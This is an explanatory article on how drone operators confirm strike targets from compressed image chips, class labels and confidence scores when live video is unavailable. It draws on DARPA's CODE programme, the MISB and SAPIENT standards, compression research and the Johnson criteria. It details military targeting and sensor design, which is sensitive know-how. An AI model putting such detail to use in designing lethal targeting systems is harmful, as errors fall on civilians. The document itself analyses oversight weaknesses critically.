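# Confirming drone targets from image chips, labels and confidence scores instead of live video

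## What does the drone send when it cannot send video?

A military drone normally sends its operator live video, which armed forces call full-motion video. People on the ground watch it, work out what they are looking at and, if the drone is armed, decide whether to attack. This requires a radio link that carries millions of bits every second without a break. Where the link cannot do that, software on the drone can examine the images, pick out objects that resemble vehicles, weapons or people, and send a short report on each. The operator then sees a small still image, a one-word label and a confidence score, and has to confirm or reject the target.

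In target confirmation, a person decides that a detected object is what the software's label says it is, such as a rocket launcher, and that the drone may attack it here and now. How well anyone can make either judgment depends first on what appears on the screen.

### One detection, from camera to reply

Suppose a drone films a road with a truck on it. The drone's onboard detection software searches each video frame for objects and classifies them. It draws a bounding box, a rectangle with known pixel coordinates, around the truck. It also assigns a class label, in this case "truck", from a fixed list that the developers chose in advance. If the list includes trucks but not ambulances, the software can only give an ambulance another label from the list or leave it unlabeled. Each label has a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83.

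The software then cuts the rectangle out of the frame and compresses it into an image chip, also called a thumbnail. The aircraft's location and the camera's direction give an estimate of the truck's position, and the frame provides the time. The chip, label, score, position and time make up the compressed evidence.

The radio sends these items when it has enough capacity. On the ground, a display might show a symbol on a map with the chip next to it and the label and score underneath. The operator sends back a much smaller message that confirms the target, rejects it or asks for another picture. The drone then attacks the object, stops tracking it or keeps following it, depending on the rules it flies under.

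The operator's reply can correct only some of the software's mistakes. A careful operator may reject a false alarm, which is a report of something that is not a target, but won't see a miss, which is a real target that the software does not report.

### Why live video gives way

The American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s took place under unusually favourable conditions. Kelsey Atherton, a reporter for the defence outlet C4ISRNET, pointed out in 2018 that crews could fly aircraft from the other side of the world only because there were no hostile aircraft in the skies and no interference on the radio spectrum. An opponent with jammers disrupts that spectrum. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton that future links would suffer from both congestion and deliberate, probably effective interference. Cameras also keep getting cheaper, so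 a drone collects more and more data that it cannot send.

Distance limits video even without enemy interference. A drone beyond the horizon often relies on a satellite, and Nick Flaherty, writing in the trade magazine *Unmanned Systems Technology* in 2019, put the delay at 600 milliseconds each way. An operator who turns the camera therefore waits 1.2 seconds to see the result, which makes it very hard to keep a moving object in view. Satellite channels can also have low bandwidth. Flaherty described software on the drone that finds people or vehicles and transmits only those parts of each frame, so that a link of 600 kilobits per second (kbit/s) can carry good video of the relevant areas, or a series of stills. Designers can therefore reduce picture area, frame rate and sharpness in many combinations before resorting to single photographs.

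Transmitting also gives away a drone's position to anyone listening for the signal. In *Drone AI and the benefits to mission autonomy*, Gerrard Cowan reports that Mark Palmer, acting chief executive of the detection-software firm Sentient Vision, thinks a drone on a covert flight is harder to detect if it transmits only in short bursts. Greg Sanders of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has no product to sell and makes much the same point in the article.

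Then there are numbers. Ten drones on one channel get a tenth of it each, and nobody can watch ten videos properly at once.

### The CODE programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's body for experimental technology, responded to these pressures with a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), the agency invited bids in April 2014 for drones that could work in teams despite jamming and poor communications, and planned three phases worth $14.3 million, $15 million and $25 million. The programme's manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, compared the aircraft to wolves hunting in a pack, and said in a DARPA announcement (2015) that they would find, track, identify and engage targets "under the command of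 a single human mission supervisor".

DARPA's *CODE*, a summary of the programme, describes the supervisor's job. Most drones of the time needed a pilot and a sensor operator, with many analysts supporting them. Under CODE, the aircraft would assess their surroundings and recommend joint actions, and the supervisor would approve or reject the recommendations and change the mission where necessary.

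Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, told Atherton in 2018 that CODE's technical specifications let developers assume no more than 50 kbit/s of bandwidth back to the human commander. He compared this to a 1990s modem and estimated that it could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object "maybe every other second". The 50 kbit/s figure rests on Scharre's account, as DARPA's summary mentions bandwidth limitations without giving a number.

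Atherton expected such pictures to be of low resolution, though perhaps good enough for people to keep track of what the drones were doing. Confirming a target is a good deal harder, and Defense One's *The US Military’s Drone Swarm Strategy Just Passed a Key Test* (2018) called it "hard to imagine" that an armed drone with minimal bandwidth could send back enough for a commander to make an informed choice. Neither journalist had a test of operators to go on, so their remarks do little to settle the disagreement.

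DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes the agency's three weeks of trials at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. The aircraft searched for and engaged planned and unexpected targets behind simulated air defences. A mission commander supervised them at first. When communications degraded or failed, they continued the mission plan "without live human direction".

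The trials therefore show that compressed evidence is useful when the link is too poor for video, but not when the link is lost. The operator then has nothing to confirm, and the drone must either hold back or act on earlier instructions. DARPA's account does not describe what the commander saw on the screen. The accounts of CODE describe a supervisor who approves the aircraft's recommendations and, in Scharre's case, a very narrow link, but they do not describe anyone approving a strike from an image chip.

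DARPA planned to end its own work in spring 2019 and hand the programme's software to Naval Air Systems Command. Stephen Kracinovich, a Navy official quoted in DARPA (2019), wanted to make the software available throughout the Department of Defense.

### What 50 kilobits per second will carry

Round numbers are enough to check Scharre's estimate. Take a video stream of 4 megabits per second, an image chip of 12 kilobytes, and a text record of 200 bytes that holds the label, score, position and time. These sizes are assumptions for illustration and do not come from CODE. Since a byte is 8 bits, an item of *S* bytes on a link of *R* bits per second, which *N* drones share equally, takes

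*t* = 8 × *S* × *N* / *R* seconds.

| Item | One drone, 50 kbit/s | Ten drones sharing 50 kbit/s | One drone, 600 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text record (200 bytes) | 0.03 s | 0.3 s | 0.003 s |
| Image chip (12 kilobytes) | 1.9 s | 19 s | 0.16 s |
| One second of video (4 megabits) | 80 s | 800 s | 6.7 s |

Live video at this quality would need 80 such links. A chip takes 1.9 seconds to send, which almost exactly matches Scharre's "every other second". If ten drones share the link, each can send one chip about every 19 seconds. A truck moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 270 metres in that time, so it may be beside a different building when the operator looks at the chip.

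Twelve kilobytes also holds a small image. A square, uncompressed colour image at 24 bits per pixel could be only about 63 by 63 pixels. Compression allows a larger image but loses some fine detail.

A text record takes a sixtieth as long to send as a chip, and the difference adds up quickly in a busy scene. If the software finds 28 objects in one frame, a single drone can send all 28 text records in under a second, but the 28 chips take 54 seconds. A designer with so little capacity will be tempted to send text for every object and chips only for a few, or only when the operator asks. These times are best cases, because error-correction codes and repeated transmissions use some of a real link's capacity, and jamming can increase both.

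### Inside a detection message

The US Motion Imagery Standards Board already publishes a format for such reports, MISB ST 0903, which is a standard for describing moving objects that software has found in video. The standard includes a data field for an image chip. West Ridge Systems' *VChip* (2022), the documentation of a software library for the standard, reproduces its text on this field. The chip is meant for low-bandwidth links, "where the operator does not have access to the underlying Motion Imagery stream".

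*Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, by ImpleoTV, another software supplier, lists the fields. One group describes the whole frame: its time, its width and height in pixels, the sensor, the camera's field of view, and how many targets the software detected and reported. Another group describes each target. Besides the items in the table below, a message can carry a target's colour, priority, velocity and past track.

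The British government's SAPIENT standard does a similar job for networks of sensors, such as those that guard a site or watch for hostile drones. Its definitions are unusually explicit, though it was not written for a drone's strike link. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) describes a system that works with information about objects rather than continually streaming raw data.

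| Compressed evidence | Field in MISB ST 0903 | Field in SAPIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Image chip | Embedded image, or a link to a stored one | Link to an image file; optional |
| Class label | Class from a named list of object types | Object type; the classification as a whole is optional |
| Confidence score | Target confidence level | Separate scores for detection and for class; both optional |
| Position | Target location | Location, or range and bearing; mandatory |
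| Time | Time stamp of the frame | Time stamp of the message; mandatory |

The picture and the class are optional in a SAPIENT report, which is complete with a time, a place and some identification codes. ImpleoTV's *Getting started with MISB 0903* gives a comparable sample message for the American standard. In it, the software has detected 28 targets in a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels and reports one of them, with a confidence of 50. The entry has a position, a priority and a colour, but no class label and no chip. The message is a programmer's illustration, not a record of a flight, but an operator who received it would know little more than that something was there.

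The message leaves out the other 27 targets. ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7* explains that the reported number counts the targets left after the system culls its detections, for example because bandwidth is short. The message still gives both totals, so a display could tell the operator how many objects it is not showing.

SAPIENT's two scores also separate detection from classification. The first is the probability that the sensor has detected a real object, and the second is the probability that the object belongs to the stated class. A sensor might report a very high probability that something is on the road but a much lower one that it is a truck. The format lets the sensor list several possible classes, each with its own probability. The display's designer decides whether the operator sees these alternatives.

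Both standards allow a message to carry a link instead of the picture. This keeps the message small, but if the picture is still on the drone, fetching it uses the same narrow radio channel and takes 1.9 seconds each time in the example above. SAPIENT includes a command that tells a sensor to take a new snapshot, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may need images to respond properly to an alert. The 2023 version of SAPIENT also changed its encoding to make messages about 60 per cent smaller, a reduction they call critical for many defence uses.

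### Which drones work this way?

It is hard to find firm public evidence, even for 2025 and 2026, of an armed drone that sends image chips instead of video and then waits for human approval. Secrecy may be part of the reason. The public evidence consists of manufacturers' claims about related uses.

The closest example is Sentient Vision's ViDAR, which searches large areas with cameras and detection software. It has flown on the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone that several navies and coast guards operate. Palmer told Cowan in 2023 that the next generation of drones would process enormous amounts of data on board and "send back just the processed data". But Cowan's article concerns uses other than attack, and Palmer did not specify whether "processed data" means chips, text or something else. Red Hat, a software company that works with Lockheed Martin on the Stalker drone, claims similar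 data savings. Sanders, the outside analyst, supports the general reasoning that onboard software reduces what a drone must transmit, but he did not assess either product.

There is still a strong commercial reason to let software choose what a drone sends. Palmer said his company was working on a 400-megapixel camera that could track every vehicle in an area of up to 100 square kilometres. At 24 bits per pixel, one uncompressed frame from such a camera would take more than two days to send over a 50 kbit/s link, so a drone with that camera and a slow link would need software to select the data. For now, the complete chain from onboard detection to a chip to approval of a lethal strike remains a design. The standards and CODE make it plausible, but no published account shows a force using it.

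### Terminal guidance is something else

Reports from Ukraine often describe drones that recognise targets and strike them through jamming. Most of these use terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. The pilot of a first-person-view drone still uses live video from its camera to fly, find a target and lock the software onto it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone finishes the approach by itself.

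CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones recognise and lock onto targets at about 1 kilometre on average in combat, and at up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. It also credits autonomous navigation with raising the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. These figures come from a study based on interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, not from an independent trial. According to the study, people still make the decision to engage.

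With terminal guidance, the operator decides while the video is still running, and the risk is that the software then drifts onto the wrong object or someone walks into the target area. Compressed evidence is used when the link is already too poor for video at the time of the decision, so the weakness is in the information the operator has to decide from. Even good evidence about terminal guidance, including the Ukrainian success rates, therefore has little bearing on whether people can confirm targets from image chips.

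Some newer practice fits neither description. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes Iryna Terekh, head of the weapons maker Fire Point, as saying that the company's system can recognise a target and make the final approach during a long loss of communication, but that a human still has to be involved at this stage. Another specialist in the report says that an operator guides the drone to the target area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it on its own. If the link has dropped by then, the operator has approved an area and a type of target without seeing a picture of what the drone attacks.

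## What has the software decided before the operator looks?

Before an operator sees a chip, the drone's software and the people who configured it have decided which objects count as detections, which frame represents each object, how much ground the chip covers, how much detail survives compression and which chip goes first. Each choice removes something, and the operator cannot tell from the chip what is missing.

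### The threshold and the list of classes

Detection software generates many candidate objects in each frame, most of them with very low scores. Developers set a threshold, such as 0.5, and the drone reports only the candidates above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and less radio traffic, but more missed objects.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Bandwidth-efficient Live Video Analytics for Drones via Edge Computing*, measured this trade-off on recorded aerial video. A small neural network, light enough to run on a drone, scored parts of each frame, and the system sent only the parts above the threshold. The researchers counted an event, such as a raft appearing in a flood, as detected if at least one of its frames got through. At a threshold of 0.5 they got these results:

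| Task | Events | Events detected | Average delay before the first frame sent | Average data rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in daily life | 62 | 100% | 0.1 s | 5.10 Mbit/s |
| Moving cars | 11 | 73% | 4.9 s | 0.03 Mbit/s |
| Rafts in floods | 31 | 90% | 12.7 s | 0.24 Mbit/s |
| Elephants | 25 | 100% | 0.3 s | 0.43 Mbit/s |

The filter missed three car events and three raft events entirely. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also let through more useless frames, and for cars, most of the frames sent were already false alarms. The average data rate for cars would fit a 50 kbit/s link, but the peak was 7 Mbit/s, 140 times what such a link can carry. A drone on that link would have to discard far more than this filter did. Newer detectors should do better than a network from 2018, though the same trade-off applies to them.

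The software reports only the kinds of object on its class list. Wang and colleagues used separate filters for types such as human bodies and rafts, and retrained them on aerial pictures because the original networks had been trained mostly on ground-level photographs. They also tried a simple filter for a raft's colour. On one video, it raised the share of reported frames that contained a raft from 41 to 84 per cent, but a drone with this filter will probably ignore a raft of another colour.

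The software makes some of these choices before take-off. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (Rudol, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) describes a search-and-rescue system that automatically picks detectors to suit each drone's computer, radio link and video compression, so how well a drone finds people can depend on the radio link available that day.

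### People the detector does not report

An operator can reject a false alarm, but a miss produces no report to reject. Suppose the software gives a truck a score of 0.9 and a person standing near it a score of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, the drone sends one report about a truck, just as it would if nobody were there. Unless the person appears in the truck's image chip, the operator cannot know that the camera filmed anyone.

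This need not be rare. The most accurate detector that Wang and colleagues tested ran on a server with the full video, and it found 74 per cent of the people at the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms. The 100 per cent in the table is compatible with this, because an event counts as detected if the detector finds it in one frame, whereas the 74 per cent counts people frame by frame. The 74 per cent is more relevant to an operator with one chip, who has only one frame.

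Much of the problem is that targets appear small in the frame. The onboard network shrinks each image it processes to 224 by 224 pixels. If the software splits a frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels into left and right halves, a person 40 pixels tall is only about four pixels tall after shrinking. Cutting the frame into more pieces preserves more detail but takes more computing time.

The system that Rudol and colleagues built merges detections from several drones into a map of probabilities. It also counts an observation with no detection as evidence, so missing a person can make the place look emptier on the map. Counting these observations is reasonable if the designers have estimated the miss rate well. But on a first search flight the drone may pass a place only once, so the error may go uncorrected.

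Wang and colleagues' drones keep all their video on board, and the ground station can request frames that the filter held back. In a small test with five cases of people pushing or pulling suitcases, these requests greatly improved recognition while adding little data. When the researchers made the filter very strict, however, too few frames arrived to trigger a request. Likewise, an operator with no reason to suspect that a person is there won't request the video.

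### One frame out of three hundred

A drone captures the same object in many frames, and the software may report the object if just one frame scores above the threshold. This helps it detect real targets, which may be visible only briefly between trees. But it also makes false alarms more likely, because the software could mistake a harmless object for a target in any one of those frames.

Take a farm trailer that has a 1 per cent chance per frame of passing the threshold for "rocket launcher". If the frames are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in *n* frames is

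*P* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If its errors are independent from frame to frame, a detector that is right about the trailer in 99 frames out of 100 has a 26 per cent chance of reporting it as a launcher at least once in one second of video at 30 frames per second. Over ten seconds, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

Real frames are not independent, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the trailer from nearly the same angle, in the same light and against the same background. If the software gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. Wang and colleagues observed that correct and false detections cluster in time, and they linked the errors to flight-specific conditions such as terrain, shade and background texture. They used this to build a second filter, which the ground station retrained every ten seconds. In three of the four tasks it removed more than 15 per cent of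 the remaining frames without losing an event, but with the cars it also removed some real ones.

If frames are so correlated that all 30 within any one second give the same result, ten seconds of video contain ten independent looks at the trailer instead of 300.

| Time filmed | Frames | Chance of a false report if frames are independent | Chance if all frames within a second agree |
|---|---|---|---|
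| 1 second | 30 | 26% | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 300 | 95% | 10% |
| 1 minute | 1,800 | almost 100% | 45% |

Correlation between frames makes a false report less likely but more convincing. On average, three frames in 300 pass whether or not the errors are correlated. Independent errors are scattered, so a rule requiring several passes in a row would remove nearly all of them. With correlated errors, the trailer occasionally passes 30 times in a row, which looks like repeated confirmation even though it is a single mistake.

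Sending only the highest-scoring frame adds a further bias. Designers have a good reason to do it, since that frame often gives the clearest view of a real launcher. But the trailer scores highest in the frame where a shadow or an odd angle makes it look most like a launcher. The operator has to catch the software's mistake from the most misleading frame, while the other 299 stay on the drone. The chip's score is also the highest of the 300, so it overstates how much the trailer usually looked like a launcher.

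Circling the object gives the camera new angles and makes the frames less alike. This helps an operator who sees several of them. If the drone still sends only the best frame, circling mostly gives the trailer more chances to pass as a target.

### The crop and the queue

Designers can have the chip include a margin around the bounding box. A margin of half the box's width and height on every side makes the chip cover four times the area. If the chip stays 63 pixels across, as in the earlier 12-kilobyte example, the truck shrinks from 63 pixels to about 31. A wide crop therefore shows what is next to the vehicle, which a tight crop removes, but it has less detail on the vehicle or takes longer to send.

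The order in which chips are sent also matters, because the link may fail or the objects may move before the last chip arrives. Sending the highest-scoring chips first gets the most likely targets to the operator quickly. *Streamlined Hybrid Annotation Framework Using Scalable Codestream for Bandwidth-Restricted UAV Object Detection* (El Khoury, Godelaine and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for emergency response that uses the opposite order. A detector on the ground examines a low-resolution version of the whole picture and ranks its detections from least to most confident. The drone then sends the most doubtful areas in full detail for a human expert to examine.

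On a simulated link of 176 kbit/s with three minutes for transmission, this was about seven times as fast as sending everything in full detail, but the share of aircraft found fell by 26 percentage points. With 30 minutes, the loss was under 3 points. The test set had only five satellite images of airports, so these figures are rough.

Putting doubtful cases first makes good use of an expert's time in map correction, but the detector's confident mistakes go unchecked. For strikes, a person would have to see every object the drone might attack, whatever its confidence score. No ordering of the queue brings up an object the detector missed, because the queue contains only detections.

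### Compression for a classifier

Separate stills take more data per picture than video, because a video encoder reuses what stays the same between frames. Wang and colleagues' footage took up about three times as much space when saved as separate JPEG images as it did as medium-quality video. Designers therefore have a strong reason to compress each still more heavily.

Ordinary image compression tries to discard detail that people are unlikely to notice, while task-aware compression keeps the features that a particular piece of software needs and discards much of the rest. The U.S. Army's research laboratory and university partners presented a method of this kind in 2020. They sent an image from White Sands Missile Range to a server in Massachusetts, and reported compression four times as effective as the current standard without a significant loss of accuracy. Tarek Abdelzaher, the project's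 academic lead, said that if the software recognises types of vehicle, for example, compression should preserve the cues that distinguish one type from another, and other "irrelevant information can be compressed away".

This makes sense when the receiver is another computer, as it was in the Army's test. A person checking a label may need details the classifier doesn't use. A classifier that separates launchers from trucks by their outline doesn't need the company name on a door, but that name might show an operator that the vehicle is civilian. Without it, the operator has only the cues that led the software to its label, and will tend to agree with the software for the same reasons.

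*A PPO-Based Bitrate Allocation Conditional Diffusion Model for Remote Sensing Image Compression* (2026) reports 21-fold compression of drone images with negligible differences in object detection. Tests with detectors do not show whether a person could use the compressed images to catch a detector's errors, which needs a test with people.

### Detail the camera never sent

A receiver can also generate imagery that was never sent. *High-ratio bandwidth reduction of video imagery for teleoperation* (Shires, Holly and Harnden, 1993) describes a system for driving Army vehicles by remote control. The system compressed each picture 25-fold and sent one frame every 3 seconds instead of 30 per second. Between the frames it received, the control station inserted 89 synthetic ones, which looked much like the missing frames. Compression and the lower frame rate together cut the data by a factor of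 25 × 90 = 2,250.

The driver saw smooth motion, but only one frame in 90 came from the camera. At 30 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers 25 metres between camera frames. Someone who stepped into the road just after one camera frame could not appear on the screen until the next.

Generative compression does something similar within a single picture. The sender transmits a very short code, and a neural network at the receiver, trained on many images, produces a realistic picture to match it. Where the code doesn't specify a detail, the network supplies a plausible one.

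Hofer and Böhme (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, inspected 552 reconstructed images by hand and found changes of meaning with all five compression methods they tested. In one picture, the number 2264-7668 became 2254-7664 and stayed readable. A JPEG of the same size made the digits hard to read, so a viewer would know not to trust them. Another reconstruction removed the people from a park. The errors were mostly in small details, and pictures of one large object against a plain background were less affected. A tight chip of a truck may therefore be fairly safe from such errors, more so than a wider view with small figures in it.

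The park picture used 0.17 bits per pixel. A 12-kilobyte chip of 256 by 256 pixels has about 1.5 bits per pixel, so a single chip does not need such strong compression. Designers are tempted to use it when ten drones share the link or when they want to show more of the surroundings.

The newest methods compress images much further. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing photographs of 256 by 256 pixels to 0.008 bits per pixel and below. At 0.008, a picture takes about 66 bytes, a third of the size of the text record in the earlier example. As the files shrank further, the score for how recognisable the content was stayed at about 87 out of 100, while the score for how well it matched the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2. At 16 bits per picture, the most extreme setting, a different random starting point could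 change what the object was. An AI model did the scoring, and the photographs were everyday scenes, so the numbers do not carry over directly to drone images. The pattern is still worrying for target confirmation, because an operator has no original to compare the picture with and can judge only whether it is recognisable.

Aerial pictures may well be harder. *TOGBench* (Jeong, You and Kim, 2026) found that image generators struggle much more with objects only a few pixels across, such as vehicles seen from above, than with larger ones. It tested image generation, not compression, so this is indirect evidence.

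Compression errors can also be systematic. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine learned compression methods on faces and found that strong compression made African faces look lighter. At about 0.02 bits per pixel, human annotators' ability to identify the original skin type of these faces dropped by 32 per cent. Two standard measures of image quality showed almost no difference between racial groups. Training on racially balanced pictures helped only in some cases, but training only on faces with the darkest skin type reduced the error. The network had apparently made faces look more like those common in its training data. A network trained mostly on military vehicles might similarly make an unusual civilian truck look more like a military one, although the study tested only faces.

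Better networks can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because noise allows different realistic scenes to produce the same message. If a truck with an empty bed and the same truck with two people in the bed could both have produced the message, the message does not distinguish them. A receiver that always draws one sharp picture from that message will be wrong about one of the two. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind. A receiver whose pictures are realistic and fit the message cannot invent details beyond a limit set by how much the scenes behind one message can differ. Below that limit, a receiver that settles too firmly on one answer will get some small details wrong.

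Invented details are hard for viewers to notice. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts from plausible details that can be recognised as false only by comparing the image with the original. In *HalluGen* (2025), two experts marked the false regions in 50 images, and their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Images with invented detail also scored higher on common quality measures than correct but slightly blurred ones.

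In the scheme proposed in *Generative Communications* (2026), the drone sends only the target and its location, and the base station generates a picture by drawing the target onto a real map. The paper claims that this keeps the view consistent with the physical environment and avoids misleading hallucinations. The map may well show roads and buildings in the right place, but the station draws a truck because the drone reported one, so the picture contains no evidence that the report was correct. An ambulance that the software had labelled "truck" would produce the same picture, and bystanders would appear only if the drone had reported them.

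*Context-Aware Information Transfer via Digital Semantic Communication in UAV-Based Networks* (2026) describes a less extreme design, in which a written task prompt guides both how the drone compresses the image and how the ground station reconstructs it. The drone still sends real image data, but if the prompt concerns launchers, the reconstruction may favour features that fit a launcher. The picture would then not give the operator a fully independent check on the label.

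### A sentence in place of a picture

The drone could also send a text description of the scene instead of an image. A vision-language model, which produces text from pictures, can write a caption that fits into a few hundred bytes. *Hybrid Bit and Semantic Communications for UAV-Enabled Wireless Power Transfer Networks* (2026) includes a mode in which the drone sends only such a description and the receiver generates an image from it. *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference in UAV-Enabled Low-Altitude Economy Networks via LLM-Enhanced Optimization* (2025) models a drone that answers questions from people on the ground. Both are research designs for civilian networks, so they are weak evidence of what an armed drone could do or how its operator would interpret the text.

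A caption such as "truck with a canvas cover, two people beside it" can give an operator details that "truck, 0.83" leaves out. A question such as "is anyone near the truck?" also takes very little data to send, but the operator can't check the answer without an image. If the model has mistaken a trailer for a launcher, it will probably describe a launcher, and a fluent description may make the mistake easier to believe.

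## What can a person recognise in a small still image?

When a chip reaches the operator with its detail intact, its usefulness depends on what the operator needs to determine. Detection means noticing that something is there. Recognition, in military usage, means telling its class, such as truck or tank, and identification means naming the exact type, such as a T-72 tank rather than a T-62. Judging activity means working out what is going on, for example whether the men behind a truck are unloading flour or loading rockets.

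The operator has to check the software's class label. To decide whether the drone may attack, the operator may also need to know the object's exact type and what it is doing.

### The Johnson criteria

Engineers usually estimate how much detail a person needs to detect, recognise or identify a target with a rule that John Johnson published in 1958. *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited* (Leachtenauer, 2003) describes the experiment behind it. Johnson showed observers military targets through electro-optical viewers and increased the distance until they could barely detect a target, recognise its class or identify it. He then put a pattern of bars at the same distance and made the bars finer until observers could only just tell them apart. The number of these bars that fit across the target measured the detail the task required.

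The unit is the cycle, which is one bar plus the gap next to it. In a digital image a cycle takes roughly two pixels. Later US Army models average the target's two dimensions by taking the square root of their product. For a target of length *L* and width *W* in metres, and a ground sample distance of *g* metres per pixel, the number of cycles is

*N* = √(*L* × *W*) / (2 × *g*).

The criteria give the number of cycles, *N*₅₀, at which observers succeed half the time. With *r* = *N* / *N*₅₀ and *E* = 2.7 + 0.7 × *r*, the chance of success at any other level of detail is

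*P* = *r*ᴱ / (1 + *r*ᴱ).

Going from 50 to 90 per cent success takes 1.75 times as many cycles. Take a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, filmed from directly above, with an average dimension of 4.47 metres:

| Task | Cycles for 50% success | Pixels across the truck | Ground sample distance for 50% | Ground sample distance for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3.0 m | 1.7 m |
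| Recognition (truck or tank) | 3 | 6 | 75 cm | 43 cm |
| Identification (which model) | 6 | 12 | 37 cm | 21 cm |

By this formula, even a small chip seems good enough for identifying a truck. The 12-kilobyte chip in the earlier example was 63 pixels across. If the truck's length fills it, each pixel covers 12.7 centimetres of ground, the truck spans 17.6 cycles, and the formula gives a 99 per cent chance of identifying it. The wide crop, which halves the truck's size in the chip, reduces that chance to 81 per cent.

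Leachtenauer's table of the criteria describes detection as deciding that the target is a military vehicle. The detection figure of one and a half pixels is enough for that only where nothing else of the target's size is nearby, which is seldom true on a road with traffic.

### Why a truck from above is harder

Most vehicles look like rectangles from above, so an observer has to rely on details inside the outline, which is more distinctive from the side. Older experiments reviewed by Leachtenauer suggest that identifying vehicles from above therefore takes more resolution. Rosell and Willson found that observers needed about 13 television lines, or 6.5 cycles, to identify tanks half the time from an oblique angle, which agrees with Johnson. When Hollanda, Scott and Harabedian tested 20 vehicles seen from directly above, observers needed 30 lines across the narrow side for tanks and at least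 45 for a mixed group that included trucks and engineering vehicles, though for a higher success rate than Johnson's 50 per cent.

The truck in the tight chip is 2.5 metres wide, so its narrow side spans only about 20 pixels. If 45 lines correspond to 90 per cent success and a line is roughly a pixel, the formula gives about a 30 per cent chance of identifying it. The standard criteria gave 99 per cent for the same chip. An earlier test by the same group, with 25 vehicles seen from above and obliquely, found that about 20 lines were enough for 80 to 90 per cent success. These results vary too much for any single figure for "pixels on target" to show that a chip is adequate.

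Leachtenauer's explanation is that observers identify a vehicle by the features that distinguish it from the alternatives, so the size of those features matters, not the size of the vehicle. He tested this on data from two studies of 12 military vehicles, which researchers had photographed from eight angles, blurring the images to imitate distance. In visible light, observers needed 18 cycles to identify the Soviet T-55 tank half the time, but with 6.7 cycles they identified the American M113 troop carrier well over half the time. They often confused the T-55 with the similar T-62 and T-72, and the American M109 self-propelled gun with the Soviet 2S3.

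Errors also depended on the viewing angle. Out of 432 possible for each view, observers made 65 from the side, 100 from an oblique angle and 180 from the front or back. The highest-scoring frame may not show the angle from which a person can best tell two vehicles apart.

Observers needed more detail in thermal images, which show heat instead of reflected light and so work at night. In the study that tested both, nine observers reached 50 per cent at 7.5 cycles in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. In the other study, which tested only infrared, the figure was 8.9. If the threshold is 11.5 cycles, the chance of identifying the truck in the wide crop falls from 81 to about 30 per cent.

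All 12 vehicles were military. An observer who confused a T-55 with a T-72 had still correctly recognised a tank. The results don't directly measure how often people mistake a civilian truck for a military one, which is the dangerous error in target confirmation.

Markings could help to prevent it. *Resolution requirements for alphanumeric readability* (2003) found that people read block letters with 90 per cent accuracy at about 2.8 cycles, or 5.6 pixels, per letter. In the tight chip, a letter would have to be 71 centimetres across to be read that accurately. Reading a company name in 10-centimetre letters on the door would require a ground sample distance of 1.8 centimetres and a camera angle that shows the door.

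*New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004) calls the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail an imaging system can show. Two systems with the same limit get the same score even if one shows all the coarser detail with much less contrast. This matters especially for compressed chips, which can lose fine differences in brightness while keeping their pixel count. The paper proposes a replacement, the targeting task performance metric, and reports better predictions for both recognition and identification. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) likewise concludes that the 1958 rule no longer reflects current research, and notes that there has been little testing of differences between people. In the vehicle studies, observers' scores varied over a range of 25 percentage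 points.

The Johnson criteria are still useful for ruling out chips in which the target is too small for anyone to identify, such as a truck four pixels across. They are much less reliable as evidence that a person will identify the target in a chip that meets them.

### A slightly tighter crop can ruin the picture

As a picture shrinks, recognition fails abruptly near the limit. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution, about 20 per cent at a time, until most viewers could no longer name the object. They used the term "minimal images" for the smallest pieces that people could still recognise.

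*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, a later re-examination, reports that the share of viewers who recognised the object fell by 71 percentage points on average between a minimal image and the slightly smaller piece. For the computer vision algorithms in the original study, the fall was 14 points.

If an object is 30 pixels long, a bounding box that is 20 per cent too short cuts off six of those pixels, which may include the one feature a person needs to recognise the object. The software's confidence might barely change, so a high score does not guarantee that a person can check the label from the image.

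The comparison between people and machines is weak because Ullman and colleagues chose the image pieces at the point where people fail, and machines may fail at different points. The algorithms are also a decade old. Still, *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), which applies the method to first-person video, describes the same contrast in earlier work on still images, where recognition dropped sharply for people and more gradually for AI models.

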